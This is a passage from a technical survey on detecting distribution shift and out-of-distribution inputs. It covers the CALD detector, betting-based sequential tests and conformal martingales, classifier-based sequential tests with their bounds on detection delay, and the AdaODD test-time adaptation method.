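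CALD tries to detect harm by briefly adjusting the last part of the model to disagree with its original predictions on a new batch while still predicting correctly on a small labelled set of ordinary inputs. These two aims conflict when the batch is familiar, so CALD raises an alarm if the model meets both too easily. With 50 ordinary batches for calibration and a nominal level of 5%, the probability of an alarm on an ordinary batch is at most 7% if all settings are fixed in advance. The main comparison lacks this guarantee because it used known OOD data to choose a setting.

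That comparison covered 14 datasets, with batches of 128 inputs. A shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The better of two versions of CALD detected at least 99% of shifted batches on six of the seven harmful datasets and 71% on the seventh. Its results on harmless shifts were mixed. On a bank marketing dataset, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, both versions raised an alarm at least 98% of the time. Several standard tests for distribution shift raised alarms on nearly everything, harmful or not.

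In a separate experiment, raising an alarm only if the model's average confidence had also dropped reduced unnecessary alarms. The average rate of correctly raising no alarm on harmless shifts rose from 50% to 83%, while the detection rate for harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. However, this approach relies on the model's confidence being accurate, because the added condition would suppress a justified alarm if the model were confidently wrong.

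Building a model that tolerates shifts is an alternative to detecting them. The same study tested a tabular model designed for data that change gradually over time. Its accuracy on shifted data was 1.4 points lower on average than the standard model's, and every shift that harmed the standard model harmed it too. Most of the shifts in the study were of other kinds, and a model's owner cannot know in advance which kind will occur.

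### False alarms in a continuous stream

A monitor that tests a new batch every day at level 0.05 has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks, even if nothing has changed. Lowering the level helps only for a limited time. Methods for continuous monitoring instead control false alarms over the whole stream.

One approach treats testing as betting against the null. Consider again the detector that flags 5% of ordinary inputs and 90% of OOD ones. A bettor starts with a capital of 1, multiplies it by 0.9/0.05 = 18 after every flagged input, and by 0.1/0.95 ≈ 0.105 after every other input. If all inputs are ordinary, the average multiplier is

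$$0.05\times 18 + 0.95\times 0.105 \approx 1,$$

so the bettor gains nothing on average. By *Ville's inequality*, the probability that the capital *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching $1/\alpha$. The expected capital is still at most 1, so this cannot happen with probability above $\alpha$. A test can therefore check the capital after every input and reject when it reaches 20, with a total false-alarm probability of at most 0.05.

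If every input is OOD, two flags in a row are enough to reach 20. If only one in a thousand is OOD and the bettor adjusts the multipliers to that share, reaching 20 takes about 390,000 inputs on average. The fixed-size test in the table above needs 717,000 inputs, but it guarantees power of 0.95 with that many.

*Conformal martingales* extend this method to an unknown null distribution (Majumdar, 2025, *Deceptive Risk Minimization*). The monitor measures the distance from each new input to its nearest neighbour among those seen so far, and ranks this distance among the corresponding distances for earlier inputs. If the distribution hasn't changed, all ranks are equally likely. The bettor gains capital if unusually large or small distances become too common.

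Majumdar also trained networks to produce features in which such a monitor detects no shift, so that a robot would learn to ignore irrelevant changes such as the colour of a table. This helps the robot work in new surroundings, but a monitor that receives only those features cannot detect the changes they leave out.

### Sequential tests based on a classifier

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, combine betting with a classifier trained on past examples of the null and of several alternatives. The bettor compares how often the classifier predicts the null with how often it predicts the label that has been most common so far. The total false-alarm probability is at most $\alpha$, and under any of the alternatives the test eventually rejects with probability 1. The average number of inputs before rejection is at most of order

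$$\frac{\log(1/(\alpha\Delta))}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more often the classifier predicts the true alternative than the null when that alternative is true.

These guarantees require the correct label to be the classifier's most common prediction under each distribution. In one experiment, the null was photographs of airplanes and the alternative photographs of birds. The classifier labelled 81% of birds correctly and called 14% of them airplanes, so $\Delta$ was 0.67. But if a stream contains both, "bird" becomes the most common prediction only when more than about 54% of the images are birds. Below that share, the test bets on "airplane" and gains nothing. To detect a small OOD share, a test must instead compare the predictions with their usual frequencies under the null.

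Hsu and Shekhar also prove limits on what these tests can do. If a test must remain valid when someone exchanges the roles of the null and the alternatives, the number of training examples from each distribution must be at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{J},$$

where $J$ is the sum of the two Kullback-Leibler divergences between the closest pair of distributions. For normal distributions with means 0.1 apart and $\alpha=0.05$, that is 300 examples.

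More training data cannot eliminate the delay in detection. Their minimax bound concerns the worst-case probability that a test has not rejected after $n$ inputs under the alternative. One part of the bound reflects the limits of the classifier and shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited training data, the probability is still at least

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{nD+\log 2}{1-\alpha}\right),$$

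where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the null from the alternative. For the same normal distributions, this gives at least 0.28 after 100 inputs. The bound is loose here, because the best fixed-sample test with 100 observations has power 0.26, so any sequential test with the same $\alpha$ must still be waiting at least 74% of the time.

### How quickly a monitor can detect a change

A shift often begins after a long period of ordinary inputs, during which a bettor who started at the first input loses capital. With the multipliers 18 and 0.105, it typically takes about 840 OOD inputs to restore the capital lost over a thousand ordinary ones. Hsu and Shekhar avoid this by starting a new bet at every input and raising an alarm when the capital of any bet reaches $1/\alpha$.

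With so many bets, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the guarantee is now that the average wait for one is at least $1/\alpha$ inputs. The average delay in detecting a real change is of the same order as the time to rejection in the original test. This delay depends on $\alpha$ only through a logarithm, so raising the guaranteed average wait from 100,000 to a million inputs increases the delay by only about 20%.

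The share of inputs that are OOD after the change affects the delay much more. For monitors that use only a detector's flags, a classical lower bound on the delay is about $\log(1/\alpha)$ divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the flags after and before the change, where $1/\alpha$ is the average number of inputs between false alarms. If the detector flags 5% of in-distribution inputs and 90% of OOD inputs, and $1/\alpha$ is 100,000, the bound is about 5 inputs when every input after the change is OOD and about 1.5 million when only one in a thousand is.

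### Learning from the incoming stream

A detector can also use the OOD inputs it has already caught to adjust its threshold. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Flagging values above 1.96 catches 53% of OOD inputs. If earlier detections suggest where the OOD inputs lie, the detector can lower the threshold to 1.35 and catch 90%. This also raises the false-alarm rate from 2.5% to 9%, so the lower threshold trades one kind of error for the other.

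Their method for images, AdaODD, compares an input with its nearest neighbours in a memory that initially contains the training examples. It adds inputs to the memory when it confidently classifies them as ordinary or OOD, and it treats a new input as more likely to be OOD if it is close to a stored OOD input. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, AdaODD reduced the share of OOD images wrongly accepted by 23% on the CIFAR-10 benchmarks and 38% on the ImageNet ones, compared with earlier methods.

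AdaODD learns from its own decisions, so its mistakes can reinforce themselves. When OOD inputs are rare, most of the inputs it flags may be ordinary, and storing them all as OOD would make it flag more inputs like them. It therefore stores only inputs whose scores are far from the threshold. This does not help when an OOD input's original score is far on the ordinary side, because AdaODD then stores the input as ordinary and similar inputs become harder to detect.
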